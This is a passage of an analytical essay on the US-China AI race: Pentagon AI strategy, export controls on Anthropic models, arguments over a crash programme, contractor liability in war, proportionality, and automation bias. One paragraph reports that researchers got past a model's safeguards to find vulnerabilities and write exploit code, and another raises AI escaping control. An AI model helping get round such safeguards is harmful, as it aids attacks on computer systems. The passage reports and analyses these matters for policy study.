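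Washington has also loosened these controls repeatedly, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats this as a sign that the United States has not raced consistently. That is a fair reading if the goal is superintelligence, but selling chips to China may be part of the race if the goal is, as Sacks put it, for the world to run on American technology.

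### The Pentagon memo of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed a six-page AI strategy for the Pentagon (Department of War, 2026). In it he calls military AI a race in which "speed wins". He also claims that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", but he doesn't estimate either risk or define alignment. His claim is much harder to accept for a system that helps to choose targets than for a chatbot that sometimes misunderstands a request for a travel form.

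Hegseth then gives orders that turn this judgement into practice:

- The Pentagon must be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and must make this a main criterion when it buys models.
- Officials must eliminate "blockers" to rapid fielding, including in policies on testing and certification, and weigh risks "as if we were at war".
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.
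- Within 180 days, new contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use", because the Pentagon must use models free of usage policies that may limit lawful military applications.

The 30-day target gives the Pentagon's testers a month at most with each new model. The contract clause removes one form of restraint described at the start, a developer's refusal of certain uses. The Pentagon and Anthropic soon had a dispute over such refusals. Hegseth leaves the law in force, so the remaining protection depends on how much the law forbids.

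A critic in Inkstick objects that the strategy measures success by how fast the armed forces adopt AI rather than by whether it works reliably. This is slightly unfair, since Hegseth also orders a measure of "mission impact". But the published text includes no measure of how often systems fail or whom they harm, and officials will probably focus on speed because their superiors rank them on it every month.

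The memo continued an existing policy. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) describes it as the third such strategy in four years. The Decoder reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main platform for generative AI, grew from 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million daily users in June 2026. Some used it for military planning and combat operations and others for routine office work, so the total is a poor measure of how much risk the Pentagon has accepted.

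### The export controls of June 2026

Five months later, the same government imposed a restriction that took two Anthropic models off the market. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use, with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for selected organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company couldn't check nationalities quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

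Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls*, the method unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic denies this, claiming in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same code. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models, including competitors', so others can repeat the comparison.

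The government let over 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the method in over 99% of cases, though the filter also blocks more harmless requests. The company promised to give the government early access to future models for testing. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to avoid a quarrel.

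This is good evidence that a government can impose restraint within days and without a new law, but weaker evidence that governments will make the race safer. The order concerned who could use the models, and it would have let Americans keep using them with the same faulty safeguard. It also applied only to Anthropic's models. DW reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, but Anthropic's other competitors could still sign up its customers. Anthropic was also not the more cautious side this time. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

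### Chinese policy

China's government mobilises mainly to spread AI through the economy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published "AI Plus" policy guidelines that aim for the use of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A country can meet such a target with models some months behind the frontier, so it loses less by coming second than a country that wants to build superintelligence first.

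The Chinese policy that most worries American officials is military-civil fusion, under which the armed forces and civilian companies are supposed to share technology, staff and facilities. A writer in The Cipher Brief claims that China can put its technology companies to work for its military "tomorrow", while the United States has to pass a bill first. The claim about the United States is doubtful, since the June order took effect at once without one. Hegseth also plans to use private AI investment for military purposes, so each government can cite the other's policy as a reason for its own.

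Competition has not stopped China from regulating AI. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content and training data, and many must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules partly serve the Communist Party's control of information, so they aren't proof that its leaders fear accidents. But they burden developers, and Chinese companies have produced strong models under them. This is evidence against the claim that a country must give up such rules to compete.

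Chinese diplomats reject confrontation but don't accept a slowdown. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI and insists that every country has an equal right to develop it. China also asks for safety testing but doesn't propose a pause. A general slowdown could keep the country that is behind from catching up, so China's position makes sense even if its leaders take the dangers seriously.

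### For and against a crash programme

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Aschenbrenner had made the fullest case for such a programme that June, in his essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to bring a military advantage comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. He thinks private companies can't protect such a technology from Chinese spies and shouldn't command it, so he expects the US government to take over by 2027 or 2028. He argues that the government could then use part of its lead to work on safety and set the terms of an international agreement.

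*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that he assumes Washington would want such an agreement. The Trump administration has announced that it seeks global dominance in AI and, the paper argues, has shown little concern about alignment. The June controls only partly answer this objection, because they dealt with hostile users and not with an AI with its own goals.

Katzke and Futerman attack the plan from within in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept its two premises, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and know this. But if both are true, China has reason to attack an American project before it succeeds. They think the United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways:

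- Its rivals have not realised what superintelligence would mean. But then they are not racing for it, and the United States has no need to race either.
- It hides its progress. This is unlikely to work, because the project would need enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning. But then the race is close, and the leader has no spare months for safety.

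The third case is especially awkward for Aschenbrenner, because the long lead he wants to use for safety work would tempt China to attack. If the first premise is true, an accident would also be worse, since an AI that can defeat any army would be very dangerous if it escaped control. An accident would be more likely too, because the leader can pull decisively ahead only if progress is extremely fast, and methods of control may then fail to keep up. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over their own country, which would make a coup easier.

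Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries should prefer mutual restraint. They assign a country a payoff of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. (Their printed table swaps the two players' payoffs in the cells where only one races.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same, so even poor verification would be enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

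The 11% figure assumes that being left behind is hardly worse than racing together. That fits badly with Katzke and Futerman's premise that a state considers being at a rival's mercy as bad as extinction. If holding back alone were worth −30, each country would need to be about 80% sure that the other would hold back too. That would require much better verification, and they admit verification would become harder if developers learned to train such systems on less hardware or across many sites.

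Their argument also doesn't apply to someone who expects AI to bring only a moderate advantage, but that person can't use the threat of total defeat to justify large risks.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to deter each other from seeking dominance through AI. If one state came close, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert operations and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. Each state knows this, so none dares to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered a similar attack to cripple China's nuclear programme.

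To keep threats of sabotage from leading to war, "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that states say in advance what would provoke an attack, let rivals see into their data centres, and build those centres far from cities. It also recommends that governments adopt AI weapons and manufacture more chips at home. Under these proposals, states would keep competing short of the point that would provoke sabotage.

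Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that projects may become resistant to spies and hackers, which would leave only the threat of missiles. That would be a dangerous way to keep the peace between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and colleagues' own advice to protect models from theft by terrorists makes the problem worse, because some of those defences would also keep out a rival's saboteurs. Deterrence also requires a line that both sides can recognise. But AI improves a little with every release, so a state might attack a harmless project or wait too long.

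### The Manhattan Project

Aschenbrenner and his critics both draw on the Manhattan Project, an example of a crash programme that lost the rival it was meant to beat. The project grew out of fear of a German bomb, which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about in a 1939 letter that the physicist Leo Szilard helped to write. In late 1944, American investigators who followed the army into Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was far from building a bomb.

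J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, later testified that his staff never worked harder to speed up the atomic bomb than after Germany, their rival, surrendered in May 1945. They tested a bomb in July, and American aircraft dropped two on Japan in August. This differs from Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a team without rivals has no reason to hurry.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. When he heard in late 1944 that the Germans had given up on building one, he asked to leave. He is the only scientist known to have left the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience, and he agreed to tell his colleagues that he was going for personal reasons. Because of this secrecy, his departure had almost no effect, whereas a researcher who resigns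 from an AI company today can warn the public.

Rotblat later gave several reasons why the others stayed. Many wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Officials had also spent about $2 billion, and James Byrnes, who directed the war economy, warned Roosevelt in March 1945 that the project would face relentless investigation and criticism if it failed. The Soviet Union could also replace Germany as the rival. Rotblat recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, say in 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

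The leaders of the Manhattan Project began it to forestall a German bomb and did not stop when that purpose was gone. The war with Japan gave them a strong reason to finish the bomb that had nothing to do with a race. Even so, a programme to beat China to superintelligence might be just as hard to stop if China turned out not to be racing, because the programme would by then have its own budget, staff and supporters in Congress.

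Spies in the Manhattan Project passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Moscow, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949. Katzke and Futerman cite these leaks as a warning that a crash programme might speed up the rival it was meant to beat.

### What a state could do for safety

There is still a serious case for government control. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that private companies may be unable to make very powerful AI safe and secure. Both the paper and Anthropic cite RAND on how hard it is to protect models from theft without government help. A government could guard data centres, vet staff and pay for safety research that earns no revenue. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research makes it easier for competitors to keep to a safe pace.

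A government could also reduce the number of racers by merging its country's developers or putting them under one authority. Suppose five companies with an enmity of 0.5 become two national projects with an enmity of 1. With μ at 2, the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues' model give these risks of disaster:

| | Five companies, *e* = 0.5 | Two national projects, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 0.20 | 0 |
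| Each team knows only its own | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Every team knows them all | 0.45 | 0.42 |

In this example, merging lowers the risk in every row even though enmity doubles, but the reduction is small if each side knows how capable the other is.

The model leaves out other drawbacks of merging. A single project gives a rival one place to attack and gives a few people great power. Its staff can no longer leave for a more careful competitor, and strict surveillance may drive away good researchers. The government also needs its own experts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that in early 2025 the Trump administration targeted all recently hired federal employees for dismissal, including most of those working on AI.

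A merger may not be necessary. If Washington ordered every American developer to test new models for two more months, none would lose customers to another American company by complying. The country would give up two months of its lead over China, which Epoch AI estimates averaged about seven months. That would use the lead for safety, as Aschenbrenner wants, without a secret project or a takeover of the companies. But an administration would have to accept losing those two months, and Hegseth's instructions to the Pentagon make that look unlikely, at least for military AI.

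## Why the same restraint is weaker in war

A developer that skips a month of testing saves the same amount whether it sells the model to a bank or to an air force. But if the model then kills someone, the developer may pay a much smaller part of the cost when the buyer is an air force. The argument that war weakens restraint goes like this:

1. Companies are careful largely because outsiders, such as courts, customers and regulators, can make harm costly to them.
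2. War stops most of these outsiders from doing so.
3. The law of war permits attacks that will foreseeably kill civilians, provided the harm isn't excessive compared with the expected military advantage.
4. When defeat seems catastrophic, governments and commanders judge the advantage to be larger, so they accept more civilian deaths.

Whether a company delays a release can depend on how much of the harm from an accident it would pay for. The invented company that had to pay for 60% of the harm waited when no rival was near, because releasing early would have added $90 million to its expected costs and waiting cost only $50 million. Now suppose it sells its model for use in a war and would pay for only 5% of the harm. Releasing early then adds $7.5 million, so it releases early even with no rival near, as it would at any share below a third. The 5% is made up, and the real share depends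 partly on who can sue.

### Suing the maker of a weapon

The U.S. Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the federal government for its employees' negligence. Its exceptions include claims "arising out of the combatant activities" of the armed forces in time of war and claims that arise in a foreign country. If an American bomb destroys a family's house abroad by mistake, the family therefore has no claim under the act, however careless the crew was.

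These exceptions protect only the government, but judges have given its suppliers some protection too. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash at sea but drowned. His father blamed an escape hatch that opened outwards, against the pressure of the water, and a jury awarded him $725,000. The justices held that a maker isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker warned the government of any dangers that only the maker knew about. They reasoned that a company facing such lawsuits would either refuse to build what the government had ordered or charge more for it. Like the argument about war, this reasoning depends on liability changing what companies do.

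In another case from the same period, the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried the partly automated Aegis air defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988. The ship's crew had mistaken it for a fighter, and all 290 people on board died. Relatives sued the US government for negligence and the makers of Aegis for design defects. In *Koohi v. U.S.*, Judge Reinhardt (1992) held that American courts could hear such claims, even from enemy civilians, but upheld the dismissal of both suits. The makers might have won at trial, because the Navy's own inquiry had found that Aegis worked and that the crew misread it. But without a trial, no court examined the design. The US government later paid the families of the Iranian victims $61.8 million under a 1996 settlement with Iran.

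In *Saleh v. Titan Corp* (2009), Judge Silberman went further. Iraqis said that employees of two contractors had abused them or their relatives at Abu Ghraib, an American military prison in Iraq. He ruled that they could not sue under ordinary tort law, because the contractors were working in a military operation under military command. The usual reasons for making people pay for harm, he wrote, are "singularly out of place in combat situations, where risk-taking is the rule". He added that soldiers must still obey the laws of war, and that victims could ask the army for compensation. One plaintiff had received $5,000 this way, although army investigators concluded that nobody had interrogated or abused him.

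The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this broad protection by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). The contractor Fluor was responsible for supervising an Afghan worker at Bagram airbase who turned out to be a Taliban operative. He built a bomb with tools borrowed at work, and the explosion killed five people and disabled Winston Hencely, the soldier who had confronted him. The army concluded that Fluor's poor supervision was the main cause. The majority held that federal law did not block Hencely's suit, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised what Fluor did. The dissenters warned that a trial could lead a jury to judge the military's decision to let the man onto the base, and lawyers to cross-examine commanders. That is a serious drawback, and it explains why judges had protected contractors so broadly.

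Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that military contractors were set to reconsider their prices and their approach to risk after the decision, which suggests that the threat of lawsuits affects how they operate.

By the same reasoning, an AI company may be safer from lawsuits when it drops a precaution at the military's request than when it overlooks a fault. The justices said in 1988, and again in 2026, that a contractor generally gets no protection for a fault in a stock product whose design the government never specified. A frontier model that the Pentagon buys off the shelf looks much like a stock product, so a wounded American soldier might be able to sue its developer over a hidden fault. But if the Pentagon tells the developer to remove a safeguard and someone then dies, the developer can answer that it did what the government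 ordered. Foreign bystanders have weaker claims than the soldier, because the decision to attack them is usually the military's own.

### The verdict against CACI

For almost two years, a verdict against CACI, a Virginia company that supplied interrogators to Abu Ghraib, was the best evidence that a contractor could be made to pay for harming foreigners in a war. In November 2024 a jury awarded three former prisoners $14 million each. Fortune (2024) reported that they accused CACI's interrogators of conspiring with military police to "soften up" prisoners before questioning, but did not claim that the interrogators had abused them directly. CACI denied responsibility and blamed the military police.

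The men had sued in 2008. The Center for Constitutional Rights, which represented them, says in *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026) that theirs was the only lawsuit by victims of post-9/11 torture to reach trial. It survived more than twenty motions to dismiss. An appeals court upheld the verdict in March 2026 by two votes to one.

In June, however, the Supreme Court ruled in another case that courts may not create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American courts over violations of international law. At most, the justices left claims for three offences recognised in the eighteenth century: piracy, violating safe conducts and infringing the rights of ambassadors. The CACI plaintiffs had only claims under this statute left. Their lawyers argued that what CACI did resembled piracy, but in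 *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026) the Fourth Circuit reversed the verdict on 28 August and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case.

The June case concerned Cisco, a technology company that Chinese plaintiffs accused of helping their government persecute a religious movement. It didn't involve a war, so the reversal doesn't show that contractors are immune in wartime. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026), the ruling closed this law to modern human rights claims in general. But people in other countries are the most likely bystanders when the American military uses AI, and they have now lost one of their few ways to sue an American company.

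Even if the verdict had survived, it would have been a weak deterrent. The $42 million award came two decades after the abuse and was about half a percent of the roughly $7.7 billion in revenue that CACI's parent company had in the year before the verdict. The damage to CACI's reputation may have mattered more. In its statement after the verdict, the company complained of nearly twenty years of "negative affiliation" with the crimes at Abu Ghraib. People could make that association only because photographs of the abuse had leaked.

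### Secrecy and exemptions

Most faults in military systems are never photographed, and governments can withhold the documents that would reveal them. In 1948 an American bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued the government. The air force refused to hand over its accident report, and in 1953 the Supreme Court allowed it to keep the report secret. The report became public about fifty years later. It described maintenance failures and revealed almost nothing about the equipment. If an army hits a family's house because of faulty targeting software, the family may never learn that software was involved.

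Secrecy also weakens the other civilian restraints. Journalists can't easily report on tests they have never seen. An employee who publicly describes a classified fault may go to prison, so those who resign may do so quietly, as Rotblat did at Los Alamos. Insurers also have less influence, because ordinary policies usually exclude war and the US government can agree to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous work.

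Constantin (2026) points out in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that the European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European developer that refuses a military use must therefore rely on its contract alone, without a regulator's support. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI also excludes national defence. The AI Act does still cover models sold for both civilian and military use.

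Constantin also reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, suggested letting the free market and conversations with industry deal with any harms. That could work for faults that bother the Pentagon, because it can buy from another company, but the people who live near a target, like the hospital patients, are not customers.

European lawmakers excluded military AI because defence is mainly the responsibility of the member states, and because the lawmakers considered the law of war a more suitable framework. So it matters how much harm that law allows.

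### What the law of war permits

The main rules on harm to bystanders are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that more than 170 states have joined. Article 51 forbids attacks aimed at civilians. It also forbids an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians, usually called collateral damage, would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This second rule is known as proportionality. The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it, though it accepts that proportionality binds its forces.

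Suppose a rocket launcher stands next to a block of flats, and a commander expects that bombing the launcher will kill five residents. If the launcher is about to fire at a barracks where 200 soldiers are asleep, most military lawyers would probably allow the strike. If the launcher is permanently broken, destroying it achieves almost nothing, so the same five deaths would be excessive. The treaty has no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage, and lawyers can reasonably disagree about the many cases in between.

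Under Article 57 the commander must also take all feasible precautions to keep the harm as low as possible. If a smaller bomb is available that would destroy the launcher and kill only one person, the commander should use it. If the launcher isn't about to fire and will leave the town in an hour, the commander should wait. If it becomes clear that the flats are much fuller than expected and the deaths would be excessive, the commander must call off the attack. These rules are demanding, but what is feasible depends partly on the military situation, so a commander in a hurry can rule out more precautions as infeasible.

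Civilian law also tolerates some deaths, such as those on the roads, but a chemical company that knew a leak would kill five neighbours couldn't use its profits as a defence. If carelessness caused the deaths, the victims' families can usually sue. But if the strike on the launcher was lawful, the treaty gives the residents' families no right to compensation, though armies sometimes pay them out of goodwill.

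Honest mistakes are seldom crimes either. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes a disproportionate attack a crime only if the attacker knew that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. A commander who reasonably trusts faulty software and bombs the wrong house has probably committed no war crime. If the family who lived there can't sue the software's maker either, the victims alone bear the loss.

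### When defeat seems catastrophic

A government that weighs civilian deaths against military advantage has to estimate what winning is worth. Suppose a strike reduces the chance of defeat by a tenth of a percentage point. If defeat would mean losing a border province, which the government considers as bad as 5,000 deaths, the strike is worth 5 lives. If defeat would mean the destruction of the country, which it considers as bad as 5 million deaths, the same strike is worth 5,000. Enmity has much the same effect on the teams in *Racing to the Precipice*.

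The words "concrete and direct" in Article 51 are supposed to rule out this kind of calculation. According to the Red Cross commentary on the treaty, the advantage should be substantial and relatively close, so a commander can't justify one strike by pointing to the survival of the nation. But when Britain and several other states ratified the treaty, they declared that they would consider the advantage from an attack as a whole, not only from its parts, which leaves some room for larger aims. The attacker also makes the estimate, usually in secret. So the claim that fear of defeat leads to more civilian deaths is mainly about how people behave under pressure, and the Second World War offers two ways to test it.

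### The bombing of cities

On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, President Roosevelt appealed to the European powers not to bomb civilians. Britain, France and Germany agreed, on condition that their enemies did the same. German aircraft were already bombing Polish towns, but Germany and Britain avoided each other's cities for months, and British bombers attacked warships and dropped leaflets instead.

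The restraint broke down in stages. After German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam in May 1940, Britain allowed its air force to attack industry in Germany. On 24 August German crews dropped bombs on central London, probably by mistake. The British bombed Berlin the following night, and in September Germany began mass raids on London.

A year later, a British study of aerial photographs found that only about a third of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. The air force kept bombing at night but chose targets large enough for its crews to hit. In February 1942 it received orders to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. Raids on Hamburg in July 1943 killed more than 30,000 people. On the night of 9 March 1945, while Roosevelt was still president, American bombers set fire to Tokyo and killed roughly 100,000.

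Fear of defeat explains the first part of this story fairly well. After France surrendered, Britain faced invasion and had few other ways to hurt Germany. But American leaders didn't fear defeat in March 1945. They wanted to end the war quickly and save their own soldiers' lives, and they had thousands of bombers and a military organisation that had grown used to burning cities. The Manhattan Project also continued after the danger that had started it was gone. An emergency may be enough to remove a restraint, which then doesn't return just because the emergency is over.

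The case is less useful for predicting what a modern army would do. In 1939 no treaty dealt specifically with bombing from the air, because governments had never adopted a set of draft rules from 1923. Additional Protocol I now forbids attackers from treating a whole city as one target just because it contains several military sites. Many armies also have lawyers who advise commanders on strikes, which the bomber forces of 1943 lacked.

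### Why nobody used gas

Poison gas seems to be evidence against the whole argument, because the main powers in Europe hardly used it against each other in the Second World War, even when they were losing. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned its use, although many governments reserved the right to use it against an enemy that used it first. The main powers had large stocks, and Germany also had nerve agents far deadlier than anything the Allies possessed. Britain planned to use gas on the beaches if the Germans landed in 1940. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider gas attacks on Germany, and they advised against it, partly because Germany would have retaliated with gas. German leaders also feared retaliation, and wrongly suspected that the Allies had nerve agents of their own.

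Armies also had reasons other than fear to avoid gas. It is less useful to an army on the move than to one attacking trenches, many officers disliked it, and the German army depended on horses, which are hard to protect. But fear of retaliation best explains who was spared. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China, both against enemies that couldn't retaliate with gas. Germany did not use it against Allied soldiers but murdered millions of prisoners in gas chambers. So restraint held where the victims' side could hurt the attacker in return, as we would expect from the first step of the argument.

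But Britain and Germany could also retaliate for attacks on their cities, and their cities were bombed anyway. A good explanation, which the economist Thomas Schelling gave in the 1960s, is that everyone can recognise "no gas" as a limit, while "some gas" raises questions about how much and where. Bombing had no such clear limit. A crew aiming at a factory could hit the houses around it, or miss by five miles and hit another district, and the people below couldn't tell whether it was deliberate.

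Precautions with AI are more like limits on bombing than like the ban on gas. A rival can't easily see whether an army has cut its testing from three months to one, or what confidence threshold its software must meet before it marks a truck as a target. Fear of retaliation also doesn't protect bystanders in a country too weak to strike back.

### Supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American philosopher Michael Walzer argues that deliberately attacking civilians is wrong except in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he borrows from Churchill. The danger must be both close and extraordinary, such as conquest by the Nazis. He thinks Britain may have been in that position when it bombed German cities while fighting almost alone, with no other effective way to attack Germany. He doesn't think the excuse still held once the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war and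 Germany was no longer winning, which was when most of the German victims died. He also rejects the atomic bombing of Japan. Even in a real emergency, he thinks, leaders who order such attacks are guilty of killing innocent people.

Some critics hold that killing innocent people on purpose is never permissible, whatever the danger. The Australian philosopher Tony Coady objects that Walzer allows the exception to states but not to other groups that face destruction, and that leaders will claim it too readily. The people who decide whether an emergency is extreme enough to justify the exception are also usually the ones most afraid of losing. In 1940, Britain's leaders overestimated what their bombers could do, so they could not have known that breaking the rule would help.

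Additional Protocol I contains no exception for emergencies. But even in peacetime, in 1996, the International Court of Justice said it could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake.

Hegseth's instruction to weigh risks "as if we were at war" applies the standards of an emergency before there is one. It is hard to defend by Walzer's test, because a Chinese lead in AI might become a grave danger but isn't imminent in the way that a German invasion was in the summer of 1940. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's forecast that a rival could soon gain a decisive advantage would disagree, but would still need to show that hasty deployment reduces the danger.

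### How armies restrain themselves

Armies can also enforce care from within, which the argument so far has overlooked. In the Abu Ghraib case, military discipline did more than civilian law. Military courts convicted several soldiers, but Silberman notes that prosecutors brought no charges against the contractors' employees and that the government sought no contractual remedies from their companies.

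Armies also sometimes adopt stricter rules than the law requires. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the American commander in Afghanistan, restricted air strikes on houses because he believed that each dead civilian created new enemies. The United Nations attributed 596 civilian deaths to Afghan government and international forces that year, 28% fewer than the year before. Other things changed too, so the rules may not explain the whole decline. McChrystal needed the support of Afghan civilians, and a commander who can win without local support has less reason to protect civilians.

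Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to check whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't bound by the treaty but has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s. These reviews can stop a weapon that is unlawful by design, such as one that can't be aimed. They are less suited to a system that makes occasional mistakes or changes with each software update. States conduct the reviews themselves and rarely publish the results.

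The Pentagon has a more specific policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires the weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic testing and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before deployment. But it doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior officials' review in urgent cases. Because the directive is a policy and not a statute, its requirements appear to be among those that Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive. The Pentagon has to tell Congress when it changes the directive but doesn't need its approval.

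Armies want weapons that work, which is the best reason to expect care from them. A missile that fails to launch may lose a battle, and one that turns on its own side is worse. Soldiers who don't trust a system will switch it off. Deadline pressure can still override this caution, as it did in the testing of the V-22 Osprey. But commanders have a strong reason to prevent this kind of failure, and less reason to prevent harm to strangers.

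Suppose a commander can choose between two settings for software that looks for rocket launchers. In an area with 100 launchers, the strict setting finds 80 and mistakes 5 civilian trucks for launchers, while the loose setting finds 95 and mistakes 40 trucks. Each launcher it misses will kill two of the commander's soldiers, and each strike on a truck will kill two civilians. Switching from strict to loose therefore saves 30 soldiers and kills 70 more civilians. A commander who counts all lives equally will choose the strict setting. One who counts a foreign civilian's life as worth less than about 43% of a soldier's will choose the loose one. (Every strike on a truck also wastes a missile, so even a commander who didn't care about civilians at all would have some reason to be strict.)

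Both settings work as the software's makers promised. More testing would give the commander better estimates of how many trucks each setting hits, but the commander would still have to choose between them. Additional Protocol I helps by requiring attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt, but it doesn't specify how much doubt should stop a machine from attacking. A developer could refuse to supply the loose setting. But if the Pentagon's lawyers considered that setting lawful, a contract that permitted "any lawful use" would leave the choice to the commander.

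## What the use of AI in recent wars has shown

Armies now use AI to search for and rank targets, and sometimes to steer a weapon through its last seconds of flight. This can weaken precautions even when the software works as promised, because people have less time to check each target and may think less checking is needed.

### More targets than people can check

Suppose an army has ten analysts, each of whom can properly check five proposed targets a day by looking at recent pictures, reading the original intelligence and finding out who else uses the building. If the analysts propose 30 targets a day themselves, they have time to check them all. Then the army buys software that proposes 500 a day. It could hire 90 more analysts. It could also attack only the 50 targets its present analysts can check, but some of the other 450 may be launchers that will fire tomorrow. Cutting each check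 to a tenth of the time is quicker and cheaper, and the army's rules would still require a check.

Attacking more targets also leads to more mistaken attacks because of errors already in an army's records. If half a percent of the buildings in a database have changed use since the army last checked them, an army that attacks 20 of the buildings will probably hit none that have changed, but one that attacks 1,000 can expect to hit five, even if its software adds no errors of its own.

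### Deciding before the enemy does

An army may also hand decisions to machines because it fears that the enemy will decide faster. Suppose an enemy gun crew fires and drives off within five minutes. An army that needs eight minutes to find the gun and approve a strike will miss it. If a person's check takes up most of those eight minutes, dropping it is the obvious way to strike in time. The enemy can reason the same way. Once both armies have dropped the check, both are worse off, as in the prisoner's dilemma, because they make more mistakes and neither is faster than the other.

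Some decisions can't wait for a person. Since 1980 American warships have carried Phalanx, a gun that can fire at incoming missiles by itself, because the crew may have only seconds to react. But a building stays where it is, so an army needs some other reason to rush a strike on one.

Haste is most dangerous between nuclear powers. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm because he thought a real attack would be much larger. Two automated forces might escalate by reacting to each other before anyone had time for such doubts, though no known war has started or spread this way.

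### Automation bias

People who are formally in charge can still lose control through automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. They may follow a wrong recommendation, or fail to look for a problem because the machine has raised no alarm.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. People can also make mistakes by misreading a machine that is working correctly, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did.

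In 2024 the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after getting advice from an AI or a human analyst. Those with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. Reliance on the advice also varied with how hard the task was, how much people trusted AI in general and how competent the adviser was said to be.

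A short training course could therefore make wary soldiers overconfident. But the participants were ordinary adults in an invented scenario who faced no real danger. Researchers have hardly tested whether soldiers behave the same way.

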